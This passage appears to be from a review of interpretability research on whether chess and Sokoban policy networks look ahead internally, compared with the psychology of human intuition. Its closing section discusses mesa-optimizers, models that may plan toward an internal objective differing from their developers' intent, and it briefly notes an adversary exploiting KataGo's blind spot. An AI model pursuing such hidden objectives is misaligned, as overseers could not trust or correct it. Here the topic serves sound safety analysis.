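As in Hex, strong play from a single pass could come from recognition or from internal look-ahead, and results on harder problems don't show which. The original network in the study by Miłosz and colleagues solved 99.9% of mates in one, 92.6% of mates in three and 58.0% of mates in five. A network that could calculate only a few plies internally would do worse on longer mates, but so would one that recognised patterns, because long mates are more varied and the network has to get every move right.

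The effect of adding layers is just as ambiguous. Ruoss and colleagues compared networks with the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers. The networks solved 40.5% of puzzles with four layers, 79.5% with eight, 81.3% with 16, and slightly fewer than that with 32. Extra layers could let a network follow a line of play further or build more complicated patterns out of simple ones.

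KataGo's trouble with rings looks like a failure of recognition, but it could also be a failure of calculation. Its developer suggested that the network had learned a local procedure for working out whether a group is safe, and that the procedure fails on larger groups.

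## What is found inside trained policy networks

To find out whether a policy network recognises good moves or looks ahead internally, researchers can read any number inside the network, change it, and see what happens to the chosen move.

Most of this work on chess has used one Leela policy network, which learned from the results of tree searches guided by an earlier network. It is a transformer with 15 layers. Each layer stores 768 numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. Within a layer, an attention part moves information between squares, and a feed-forward part then processes each square separately. After the last layer, the network scores each move using only the activations on the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands, called the target square.

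This design suggests that if the network considers future moves, it may store information about them on the squares those moves involve. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea in three ways.

### Puzzles chosen to need look-ahead

The researchers began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. Each had one winning first move and a best line of at least three plies: the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. They used a much smaller Leela network to pick out the hard ones, and kept a puzzle only if it passed three tests:

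- The small network gave each of the player's moves in the line a probability of at most 10%.
- The large network gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- The small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so the line was more or less forced.

About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the total. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, often because the player has sacrificed a piece there. In the unfiltered puzzles the figure was 47%.

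This is a sensible way to find look-ahead if it exists, but it can't show how often the network uses it. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position. The filter also can't guarantee that a puzzle needs look-ahead. The large network has about 280 times as many parameters as the small one, so it can store many more patterns, and it may solve some of the puzzles by recognizing patterns that the small network never learned.

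### Swapping activations between positions

Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information stored in a particular place. Researchers run the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version of it. They then rerun the original puzzle, replacing the activations on one square in one layer with those from the altered version. If the correct move becomes less likely, that square held information that the network needed in that layer.

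The change to the position has to be subtle, or almost every square would matter. Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred versions of each position by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. They looked for a version that made the large network stop choosing the correct move but hardly affected the small network. This focuses the test on what the large network does that the small one can't.

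They measured the effect as a drop in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct move. In the early layers, the altered square mattered most. In the middle layers, the most important square was often the target of the third ply, where the player's *next* move would land. Patching it at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the targets of the first and third plies, the square with the largest effect in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to cut 50% to 37%. In the late layers, the target of the first ply mattered most.

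Patching therefore shows that the network uses information stored on the square of a future move, but that information may not be about a move. A weak square next to the enemy king already matters in the current position, so a network that only recognised weak squares might also store something crucial there. Patching the target square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect, and the researchers aren't sure why.

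### Cutting connections between squares

Attention ablation tests whether information has to travel along a particular route. Each layer of the Leela network has 24 attention heads, and each head computes a 64 × 64 table of weights that control how much information every square takes from every other. Setting one weight to zero blocks only that route. If the network then gives the correct move a lower probability, it was using the route, though the test doesn't show what information travelled along it.

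In one notable head, L12H12, the largest weight carried information from the target of the third ply to the target of the first in 29.8% of the puzzles. Look-ahead needs a connection like this, because the consequences of a later move have to affect the choice of the first one. Setting this one weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million such weights in the network, lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would cut a probability of 50% to 18%. Removing this weight had a larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together.

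Jenner and colleagues also found heads whose weights follow the moves of one kind of piece: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third ply will put a rook on a square, the rook heads could compute what it would attack from there. To test this, they blocked information from leaving that square, only in the heads for the kind of piece that would arrive. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with lines longer than three plies. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

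The second result is harder to explain as recognition of weak squares, because it depends on which piece will land on the square. But the effects were weaker in puzzles where the first two plies have different target squares. In those puzzles, zeroing the other weights in attention head L12H12 had a larger effect than zeroing the supposed look-ahead weight. Part of this mechanism may be specialised for sacrifices.

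### Reading the later move from the activations

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train separately to predict something from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information in an accessible form. But the network may not use that information, and the probe may have computed part of the answer itself.

Jenner and colleagues built their probe to resemble an attention head. Given the target square $t_1$ of the first ply, it gives each square $y$ a score:

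$$\text{score}(y) = h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V\, h_{t_1} + c$$

Here $h_y$ and $h_{t_1}$ are the activations on the two squares, and the probe learns $U$, $V$ and $c$ from examples. It predicts the square with the highest score as the target of the third ply. After layer 12, the probe was right on 92% of new puzzles.

A probe trained on a copy of the network with random parameters was right 15% of the time, compared with less than 2% for guessing among 64 squares. Even a random network passes on the positions of the pieces, so a probe can learn some regularities from them. Training the network accounts for the rise from 15% to 92%, but this doesn't prove look-ahead. A trained network also represents attacks and defences better, and the probe might be able to predict the third ply from those.

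The case for internal look-ahead depends on combining the tests. The probe shows that information about the next move is present, patching shows that the network relies on what is stored on the relevant square, and ablation shows that some of this information travels to the square of the immediate move. Each result has another possible explanation, but it is hard to find one that explains all three. The evidence is good that the network looks two plies past its own move in these puzzles, where the line is nearly forced.

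### Seven plies and two lines

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) applied the same tools to longer lines in the same network, including about 2,200 puzzles with seven-ply solutions. The probes were less accurate for more distant moves. For the seventh ply, they were only slightly better than probes on an untrained network, and patching that move's target square had a small effect. The signal therefore disappears at roughly seven plies, and the network can't reliably look that far ahead.

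The results also depended heavily on the kind of position. Information about the player's next move mattered most when the opponent had just captured the piece the player moved, and the player then continued on a different square. It mattered less when all three moves landed on different squares, and least when the player's next move captured the piece the opponent had just moved. The same order held for the fifth ply and, less clearly, for the seventh, so Cruz suggests that the network reuses similar mechanisms at different distances.

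The importance of individual heads also depended on whether the line ended in checkmate. L12H12 was more important when it did, and a neighbouring head, L12H17, was more important when it didn't. A general procedure for looking ahead shouldn't need separate parts for checkmates, but a collection of shortcuts for common sequences might well have them. Reusing those shortcuts at several depths would still make them more flexible than memorised positions. Cruz acknowledges that the study can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

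Following one line also falls far short of searching a tree, which involves comparing alternatives. To look for such comparison, Cruz filtered four million puzzles down to 609 in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Patching the first target square of one line made the network favour the other line, and patching the square of the player's next move in one line often did the same.

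The network therefore seems to use information about the future of both lines. But it must divide its probability among the available moves, so weakening one of two leading candidates will usually strengthen the other, even if the network never compares them before the final step. L12H12 also appeared to carry information within each line separately. That pattern is closer to evaluating two lines side by side than to tree search, which uses early results to decide which lines to extend. The samples were also small, with 36 to 111 puzzles in each group Cruz analysed.

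### Correct moves that disappear

The logit lens shows which move a network would choose if its calculation stopped early. Researchers send the activations from a middle layer straight to the part of the network that normally produces the final probabilities, skipping the layers in between. (Logits are the raw scores that the network converts to probabilities.) The method can't prove that the network has settled on a move, because later layers may use the same activations for something else.

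Sandmann and colleagues adapted the logit lens to the Leela network and checked that it gave meaningful results by having each layer play chess:

| Layer read | Input | 0 | 5 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 (full network) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | 351 | 609 | 993 | 1,082 | 1,117 | 1,356 | 1,670 | 2,268 |

Every layer played better than the one before it, and the last layer alone added about 600 points. Even so, the top-ranked move can change several times from layer to layer. In one puzzle, a knight sacrifice leads to checkmate on the next move. The earliest layers ranked queen moves and captures highest. The knight sacrifice moved into first place at layer 6 with 27% probability, fell behind a check that loses the queen, returned to first, and then fell behind a rook move. It finished first with 88%.

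In other puzzles, the network ranks the correct first move highest at some middle layer but not in its final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles" and collected 8,648 of them, using nearly the same difficulty filters as Jenner and colleagues. They also required the full network to find the player's remaining moves once the earlier ones had been played. With the same difficulty filters, the network solved 23,601 puzzles.

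Most of the forgotten solutions, which the network ranks first and then drops, are forceful. In 87.3% of the puzzles the player gives up material, and 45.6% end in checkmate, about half of them in two moves. In 68.3% of the puzzles, the network chose a quiet move instead. In the Einstellung experiments, a familiar solution kept players from finding a better one, whereas this network had already ranked the better move first.

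### Does look-ahead fail in these puzzles?

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles to see whether a breakdown in look-ahead could explain the forgetting. The results were similar to those for solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. Patching indicated that look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the puzzles they could test. Probes identified the later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Probes on an untrained network were also less accurate on the forgotten puzzles, so part of the difference comes from the puzzles themselves.

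The middle layers could still have found the answer by luck, because they tend to produce checks and captures, which are usually the solutions to these puzzles. If this tendency were the only explanation, cutting the look-ahead route should make little difference to the middle-layer answer.

The researchers tested this on 2,068 puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer. Zeroing the look-ahead weight in L12H12 stopped the correct move from ranking first in 29.9% of them, compared with 5.8% when they zeroed the most active other weight in that head. When they also cut the matching route in a second head, the figure rose to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for the equivalent control.

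Look-ahead therefore contributed to many of the lost answers. These figures are lower bounds because the information may travel by other routes, but they don't show how many of the remaining answers came from a simple preference for forceful moves. "Look-ahead works normally" fairly describes the mechanism across these puzzles, but it doesn't mean the network calculated every solution.

### A preference for safe play

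The network's final feed-forward layer causes much of this forgetting. The correct move still ranked first in 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles after the last attention layer but, by definition, in none of them after the feed-forward layer that follows.

To find out what the late layers were adding, Sandmann and colleagues borrowed measures of king safety, threats and other chess concepts from an old version of Stockfish. For each layer, they calculated how much its preferred moves would change a concept $c$ on average:

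$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(s_m) - c(s)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that layer $\ell$ gives to move $m$, $s$ is the current position, and $s_m$ is the position after the move. Early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. Late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

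This shift could be a coincidence, so the researchers used activation steering to push the network in the opposite direction. They calculated which change to the activations would most increase the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats, averaged over 10,000 positions from ordinary games. They then subtracted a fixed amount of that change on every square at layer 13, just before the last layer.

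On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, steering raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%. The steered network solved 519 puzzles that the original network had missed and failed 129 that the original had solved. With the same settings, steering recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which had not been used to choose those settings. Random changes of the same kind helped much less.

The result is good evidence that a preference for safety is one cause of the mistakes. But with steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved, so steering does more than uncover answers the network had already found. Making a network more aggressive helps with puzzles because many of them begin with a sacrifice, a check or a capture.

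Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the effect came only from favouring those types of move. Concepts that were better at picking out such moves did tend to work better for steering, but three of the four safety-related concepts worked better than this tendency could explain. The researchers haven't traced how the network implements the preference. They steered only one network, although they found forgotten puzzles in several others.

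### An amortization gap with a visible cause

When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on these puzzles, the solution received 93.1% of the visits on average and was the most visited move in 99.4% of cases. The network's final output typically gave the solution a probability of only about 16%, so imitation of the search cannot explain why the network drops the correct move.

This is an amortization gap in its plainest form. The training loss shows how the last layer affects it. A lower loss means a closer match to the search:

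| Average loss against the search's visit shares | Just before the last layer | After the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten puzzles | 1.72 | 2.22 |
| Solved puzzles | 1.03 | 0.52 |

Some contrast between the two groups is inevitable because they were chosen by what the final output got right. But the last layer also adds about 600 Elo points in ordinary games, which suggests that its adjustments are usually sound. A network has to use the same parameters for every position. If quiet, safe moves are usually best in its training games, a general preference for them lowers the average loss, even though it is wrong in a few unusual positions. A search of one of those positions would find the exception, but training probably never included such a position.

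Adding search closes the gap because the network evaluates the position more accurately after the winning move than before it. In the forgotten puzzles, its value output initially gave the player a 21.6% chance of winning and a 36.3% chance of losing. After the solution was played, the estimated chance of winning was 75.6%. Tree search only has to try the move to get this second estimate, and it then visits the move more often because the estimate is high.

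The next table gives the share of forgotten puzzles in which the program found the right first move. In the second row, the program ran the same search but took move probabilities from just before the last layer.

| Positions searched | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal policy | 0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| Policy without the last layer | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |

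Searching just eight positions fixes more than half of the mistakes, and the two versions become almost equal as the search grows. The last layer mainly increases the amount of search needed to find the solution. In the few puzzles where the training search still missed the solution, the value output usually rated the position after the correct move as losing, so the search was unlikely to return to it. KataGo's search missed the danger to its rings of stones in much the same way.

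### Deeper layers at higher simulated skill

Maia-3, which was trained to predict human moves, takes a player's rating as an input, so researchers can change the skill level it imitates without changing its parameters. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, used this to study which parts of the network matter most at each level.

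The version studied has eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, with 16 attention heads in each. Litman removed the heads one at a time and recorded how much each removal changed the score of a particular move. If $m_\ell$ is the total effect of the heads in layer $\ell$, the average depth of the work is

$$\frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell}$$

The moves were forks that attack the enemy king and queen at the same time. As the rating input rose from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100, the average depth increased at every step, by a total of 0.88 layers for knight forks and 0.52 to 0.55 for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. For knight forks, more than 60% of the increase came between 700 and 1200.

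Litman compares this to the finding by van Opheusden and colleagues that planning depth grows with skill, but the two kinds of depth are different. A deeper layer comes later in the network's calculation but doesn't necessarily represent a later move in the game. Quiet moves and blunders also relied on deeper layers at higher ratings, although the network became less likely to play the blunders.

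Longer puzzles didn't produce a larger shift either. Compared with the best other move in the same position, the extra shift was 0.15 layers for mates in one, 0.10 for mates in two and 0.12 for mates in three. If the deeper layers were following longer lines, the extra shift should grow with the length of the mate.

The results for individual heads suggest a different explanation, in which the network may be adding more specialised recognition of forks to a simple early version. One head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount at every rating. Two later heads contributed four to eight times as much to knight forks at 2500 as at 700, and the attention weights of one of them closely followed the knight's move. Because the study removed only attention heads, it doesn't show whether the feed-forward layers changed in the same way.

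### Planning in Sokoban

The clearest evidence that a network can learn to plan comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes across a grid onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a puzzle impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error, with no search program and no built-in model of what its actions do.

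They proposed three requirements for planning. The network must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and choose its actions under their influence. They tested each requirement separately:

1. They trained probes to predict, for every square, whether the network would later push a box off it and in which direction. These did far better than probes that saw only the board, so the probes weren't simply solving the puzzles themselves.
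2. They watched the predicted routes develop during the calculation. Routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets at the same time. In one example, the network began with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked.
3. They changed the activations that represented a plan, and found that they could steer the network into carrying out a different one.

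The second test relied on the researchers' interpretation of examples, so it is the weakest of the three. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) supports its conclusion with stronger evidence by working out part of the mechanism in another network of the same design. This network's activations form 96 grids that correspond to the board. In 59 of these, called path channels, a high value on a square usually means that a box or the player will later move from there in a particular direction. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Doing it to 37 path channels chosen at random lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference.

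The parameters connecting these channels extend a route one square at a time, straight ahead or around a corner. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along the route and erase its last few steps. Another route can then take over, which is a simple form of backtracking. When routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. Jenner and colleagues could not give a comparable account of how Leela extends or abandons a line.

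Sokoban is easier to plan for than chess because there is no opponent. The Sokoban network repeats its three layers three times before each action and keeps its activations from one action to the next, so it can continue working on a plan. Leela's policy network runs its layers once per move and starts afresh at the next. The Sokoban network was also never trained to imitate a search, so its planning isn't amortized search, but it shows that ordinary training can produce a planning procedure that nobody programmed.

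Taufeeque and colleagues also used their account of the mechanism to improve the network, which had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, where routes are short. They made the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong. This helped the network maintain longer routes, and it then solved a puzzle on a 40 by 40 board.

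## Whether human intuition is a fair guide to policy networks

Anthony and colleagues compared neural networks to System 1 because the networks choose actions "with no lookahead". The experiments on Leela and Sokoban cast doubt on that reason. The comparison might still hold if lookahead has little to do with the difference between System 1 and System 2. That depends on which features of System 1 are essential, and psychologists disagree about this.

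### What defines System 1

Jonathan Evans, whose early work Anthony and colleagues cited for the two systems, has since given up the labels System 1 and System 2. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, explain that "System 1" wrongly suggests a single system in the brain, when the label covers emotional reactions, inborn abilities and skills practised until automatic. They prefer the terms Type 1 and Type 2 processes, and they treat most of the usual contrasts, including fast and slow, as typical features that may be absent.

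They define a Type 1 process as autonomous. It starts whenever its trigger appears and runs without deliberate control, so it needs little working memory. A Type 2 process depends on working memory and involves "cognitive decoupling", which means keeping an imagined situation separate from the real one. A chess player does this when picturing the board after a capture. Speed is not part of either definition, and Evans calls it a fallacy to conclude that a process is Type 1 because it is fast.

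Critics think the distinction between fast and slow thinking should be abandoned. Keren and Schul argued in 2009 that the features attributed to each system often occur without each other. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer argued in 2011 that six either-or features allow 64 combinations, while a two-system theory allows only two. Evans and Stanovich reply that no dual-process theorist ever predicted that the features would always occur together, and that one defining contrast is enough to support the distinction.

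Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Insidious Number Two*, answer that a theory can't predict anything from a defining feature that correlates with nothing else. They also quote several passages in which defenders of the theory, including Evans and Stanovich, still describe Type 1 processes as fast and undemanding. Melnikoff and Bargh are right about the inconsistency, but the narrower theory does make predictions. In experiments on logical reasoning, people accepted invalid arguments 71% of the time when the conclusion was believable ("some addictive things are not cigarettes"), compared with 10% when it was absurd ("some millionaires are not rich people"). Time pressure, or a second task that occupied working memory, made people rely more on believability and less on logic. If these conditions had only made the task harder, the additional errors should have been random.

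This evidence supports a difference between quick default answers and effortful reasoning, but it doesn't show that every mental process belongs to one type or the other. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on Evans and Stanovich, finds their final theory similar to the single-process view they oppose. Sherman and Klein (2023) conclude that researchers have to test which features a particular process has.

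Evans and Stanovich distinguish autonomous processing from hypothetical thinking, and a policy network appears to have some of both. It is clearly autonomous, since it runs the same calculation for every position and can't stop early or continue longer. Leela's network also keeps nothing in memory from one move to the next. But it appears to use information about a later move while its input is still the current board, which is at least a rudimentary form of hypothetical thinking. This may fall short of true decoupling, because nobody has shown that the network represents the whole board as it would look later. Calling a policy network "System 1" therefore doesn't settle whether it looks ahead.

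Thompson (2013) suggests in *Why It Matters* that Type 2 processes can also start automatically, although they need working memory to finish. A master may therefore begin calculating at first glance, without having decided to. In experiments by Robbins and colleagues, doing a second task at the same time worsened the move choices of strong and weak players about equally, which suggests that working memory contributes to masters' moves too, at least in tactical positions.

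### Recognition and its critics

In Herbert Simon's simpler view, a cue in the situation gives an expert access to stored information, which provides the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition", he wrote in 1992. On this view, a nurse who senses that a baby is seriously ill is doing much the same as a child who recognises a dog without being able to say how.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, rejected this account in *Mind over Machine* (1986). They described learning as a progression in which beginners break a situation, such as a chess position, into features and apply rules to them, while masters respond directly to the whole situation instead. If they were right, a store of separate patterns with moves attached would not explain what is distinctive about mastery.

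As evidence, they described asking the international master Julio Kaplan to add up numbers, read aloud about once a second, while playing at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. Kaplan more than held his own. The demonstration is striking, but it is a weak test because, without games in which Kaplan played undisturbed, nobody can tell how much the arithmetic hurt his play. Adding spoken numbers also relies heavily on verbal memory, and Robbins and colleagues found that spatial interference affects chess players but verbal interference hardly does.

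Policy networks partly support both accounts. Nobody gave Leela's network a list of patterns, and its output can depend on every square at once, as the Dreyfus brothers would expect of a master. Yet researchers have found parts of it with recognisable functions that they can test, such as the attention heads that follow knight moves.

Neither account includes looking ahead in the intuitive step itself. Simon held that a player looks ahead by imagining a move and then recognising something in the new position, while the Dreyfus brothers held that a master usually has no need to calculate. If the Leela findings are right, a quick response can include a little looking ahead, which neither theory of human intuition predicts.

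### When intuition deserves trust

The psychology of intuition is more helpful on when to trust it. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually think of a single plan, run through it in their minds and carry it out if it seems to work. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying people who were confident but wrong. They wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) expecting to disagree, but agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must contain reliable cues, and the person must have enough opportunity to learn them. Chess meets both conditions, while long-range political forecasting fails the first. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that researchers have largely agreed since the 1990s that expertise develops only under specifiable conditions.

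In most respects, training on search results meets these conditions better than human practice does. The rules never change, and the network is trained on the search's output for every position, whereas a person may find out only who won.

Self-play can leave a program's mistakes uncorrected, though, because neither side takes advantage of a mistake that both make. Kahneman and Klein retell a more serious case of misleading feedback, in which an early twentieth-century physician seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease and kept confirming an intuition that was wrong.

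Evans and Stanovich add that learned responses work well in a "benign" environment but poorly in a "hostile" one, where other people arrange the cues for their own benefit, as advertisers do. The adversary that beat KataGo created a hostile environment by steering the game towards rings of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe. KataGo's confidence stayed high almost until it lost the stones. Kahneman and Klein warn that people's confidence is also a poor sign of whether an intuition is correct.

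They also name chess as one of the few activities in which a master never meets a genuinely new challenge. That may be true of games between people, but KataGo had played far more Go than any human and still met a new challenge when researchers trained an opponent to find one.

### Where masters' knowledge comes from

In expert iteration, the network learns from searches guided by an earlier version of itself. If people learn in the same way, a master's intuition should come mainly from the master's own calculations. Masters may instead absorb much of it from other people's games and analysis.

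In *The role of deliberate practice in chess expertise*, Charness, Tuffiash and colleagues (2005) asked two large groups of tournament players how they had spent their time on chess. Serious solitary study predicted skill better than tournament play or formal instruction. Grandmasters had spent about 5,000 hours studying this way in their first decade of serious chess, nearly five times as much as intermediate players.

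Burgoyne, Nye and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Domain-Specific Experience on Chess Skill*, combined the two groups and reanalysed the data from 377 players:

| Measure | Correlation with a player's highest rating |
|---|---|
| Hours of serious study | 0.58 |
| Number of chess books owned | 0.58 |
| Hours of tournament play | 0.43 |
| Years of private instruction | 0.38 |
| Years of group instruction | 0.30 |

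After accounting for study and instruction, tournament play explained only another 0.6% of the variation in ratings. Players presumably calculate hardest in tournaments, so this is some evidence against the idea that intuition comes mostly from a player's own searches. But people who studied more also played more (a correlation of 0.60), which makes the two effects hard to separate. Players also estimated their hours from memory, and strong players may buy more books because they are already strong.

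*Not All Practice Is Created Equal*, a newer study, used time-stamped records from 44,213 Chess.com players, so it did not rely on their memory of how they had practised. The players spent more than 90% of their time playing games, but activities that resembled deliberate practice were 3.61 times as efficient at raising their ratings. The players chose their own activities, so some of the difference may come from which players chose to practise.

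Studying chess can involve calculation. In one common exercise, a student covers the next move of a master game, works out a move and then compares it with the master's. The student learns from both their own search and the master's move, and none of these studies measured the two contributions separately.

The evidence therefore fits Anthony and colleagues' claim that deep study improves intuition, but it doesn't show that players learn mainly from their own searches. Most serious players learn from a large body of knowledge that other people worked out. In this respect, they are more like the first AlphaGo, which learned from human moves before it improved by playing, than AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules. Chang and Lane, however, describe an exceptional young player who had spent little time studying alone.

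Experience also doesn't fully explain how good people become. Burgoyne and colleagues' model left more than a third of the variation in peak ratings unexplained. Players who started serious chess earlier reached higher ratings even after the researchers accounted for study, play and instruction, and nothing in expert iteration corresponds to starting young. An earlier study found that about one in four players who started seriously before the age of 13 reached international level, compared with one in 55 of those who started later.

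### The comparison, property by property

| Property | Skilled chess player | Policy network trained on search | How well the comparison holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of stored judgement | Own analysis, mixed with other people's games and books | Results of tree searches, often guided by earlier versions of the network | Partly |
| Amount of experience | Roughly 10,000 hours | Often millions of games | Poorly |
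| Computation per decision | Varies, and the player can continue | Fixed | Only for a player's first idea |
| Noticing when to think more | Fairly good, with serious lapses | Absent unless a surrounding program adds it | Poorly |
| Typical errors | A familiar idea hides a better one | A usually sound preference is wrong in an unusual position | Similar results, different demonstrated causes |

A network can train on far more positions than a person can study. Someone who examined one position a minute for 10,000 hours would see 600,000 positions. Stockfish scored about 530 million for Ruoss and colleagues, nearly 900 times as many. People must either learn far more from each position or rely more on calculation and general knowledge. Either way, how much a master can do at a glance is weak evidence of how much a network could store.

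Chessformer also differs from human players by doing the same amount of computation for every move, whether it faces a mate in one or a complicated endgame. A person who sees an obvious recapture can play it at once and save the time for later. Russek and colleagues found that players think longer when thinking is more valuable. But their sense of when to do so can mislead them. Evans and Stanovich report that people who feel sure of a first answer spend less time reconsidering it, even in tasks where confidence is unrelated to accuracy.

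A policy network's probabilities could provide a similar warning, since a nearly even split between two moves suggests a difficult choice. But the network can't act on the warning, because a single pass has no step for checking its own answer. Such a check would have helped in the forgotten puzzles, in which Leela's network ranked the right move first in a middle layer but not in its final output. Sandmann and colleagues found that in 97% of these puzzles, the network's own value output gave a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move the network chose. Running the network on those two positions would therefore have exposed nearly all the mistakes. Zhang and colleagues partly addressed this problem in Allie, which searched longer where it predicted that a person would think longer.

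In the forgotten puzzles, the network found the better move but then chose another that looked reasonable. Players in the Einstellung experiments also chose a reasonable-looking move when they were capable of finding a better one, but they had seen the familiar move first. That familiar solution was a queen sacrifice, whereas the network tended to replace sacrifices with quiet moves. In a general set of puzzles, 57% of the forgotten ones involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the ones the network solved.

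The remedies suggest different causes. Removing the familiar solution from the position helped the players, while weakening a preference for safe play helped the network. Researchers have therefore demonstrated a biased search in people and a misplaced preference in the network. The causes could still be more alike than these results suggest, because nobody can read a master's thinking layer by layer. A better move might occur to a player and disappear before the player becomes aware of it.

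### From "no search" to "no planning"

Comparing a network to intuition can also suggest that the network is safe. In writing about AI safety, a tool is a system that answers the question someone gives it, while an agent chooses actions for the outcomes they will bring about. Agents cause more concern, because a system that works out how to reach a goal may find a harmful route that nobody foresaw. If a policy network has "only intuition", it seems to be a tool. The argument has four steps:

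1. A policy network chooses its move without running a search program.
2. A system that runs no search program doesn't work out where its moves lead.
3. A system that doesn't work out where its moves lead doesn't plan.
4. A system that doesn't plan is more of a tool than an agent.

The best support for the argument is the distinction between direct and amortized optimization, which Beren Millidge set out in the 2022 essay from Conjecture. A direct optimizer, such as a tree search, finds better answers when it has more time, but it also gets better at exploiting any flaw in its objective. A policy network returns the same probabilities however much time it has. In unfamiliar situations, it is more likely to blunder than to discover an ingenious new strategy. Its behaviour also depends on its training data, which developers can inspect and change.

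*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) explains why the argument can still fail. Training selects a model for its results, however it gets them. When problems vary a lot, a general procedure for finding good actions may use less of a model's capacity than a separate response to each kind of problem. Training could therefore produce what the paper calls a mesa-optimizer, a model that itself searches for actions or plans that score well on an objective represented inside it. That objective might differ from the one the developers trained it on.

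The argument fails at step 2, which holds only if the network has no internal look-ahead. Step 1 rules out only an outside search program. Leela's policy network and the Sokoban network both appear to look ahead without running one.

To show that Leela's network is a mesa-optimizer, we would need evidence that it generates options and compares them by some internal objective. Showing that step 2 is false doesn't provide that evidence. So far, Cruz has found signs that the network considers two lines of play, but not that it uses early results to decide which line to extend. The Sokoban network comes closer, since its candidate routes compete with each other.

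A single pass still limits how much planning a network can do. Leela's network can't spend longer on a promising line or carry a plan over to its next turn. But these limits come from its design and don't apply to every policy, since the Sokoban network can keep developing a plan between actions.

Step 4 is doubtful as well. Even if Leela's network never looked a ply ahead, it would still have learned from searches that chose moves for their results, so most of that choosing would have happened during training. Its moves would still work together towards checkmate against an opponent trying to prevent it. People can reasonably disagree about whether to call such a network an agent, but it can pursue a goal effectively without planning when it moves. It would, however, be worse than a search at finding new ways to reach the goal, which is the part of Millidge's case that matters most for safety.

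Finding a planning mechanism in a network also doesn't guarantee that the network will act on it, as the forgotten puzzles show. Sandmann and colleagues point to similar results in language models given prompts that contained false examples. Researchers could read the correct answer from the middle layers, but later layers replaced it with a wrong one that matched the examples. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

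A surrounding program can also remove the limits of a single pass, and even a very short search did so in many of the forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues note that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, work similarly. The language model acts as a policy that guides a search through possible chains of reasoning, and training then teaches it to reproduce the successful ones, much as an apprentice network learns from a tree search. This written search affects the final choice more in some tasks than in others. In four-in-a-row, Chen and colleagues found that deeper lines in the text had little effect on the move.
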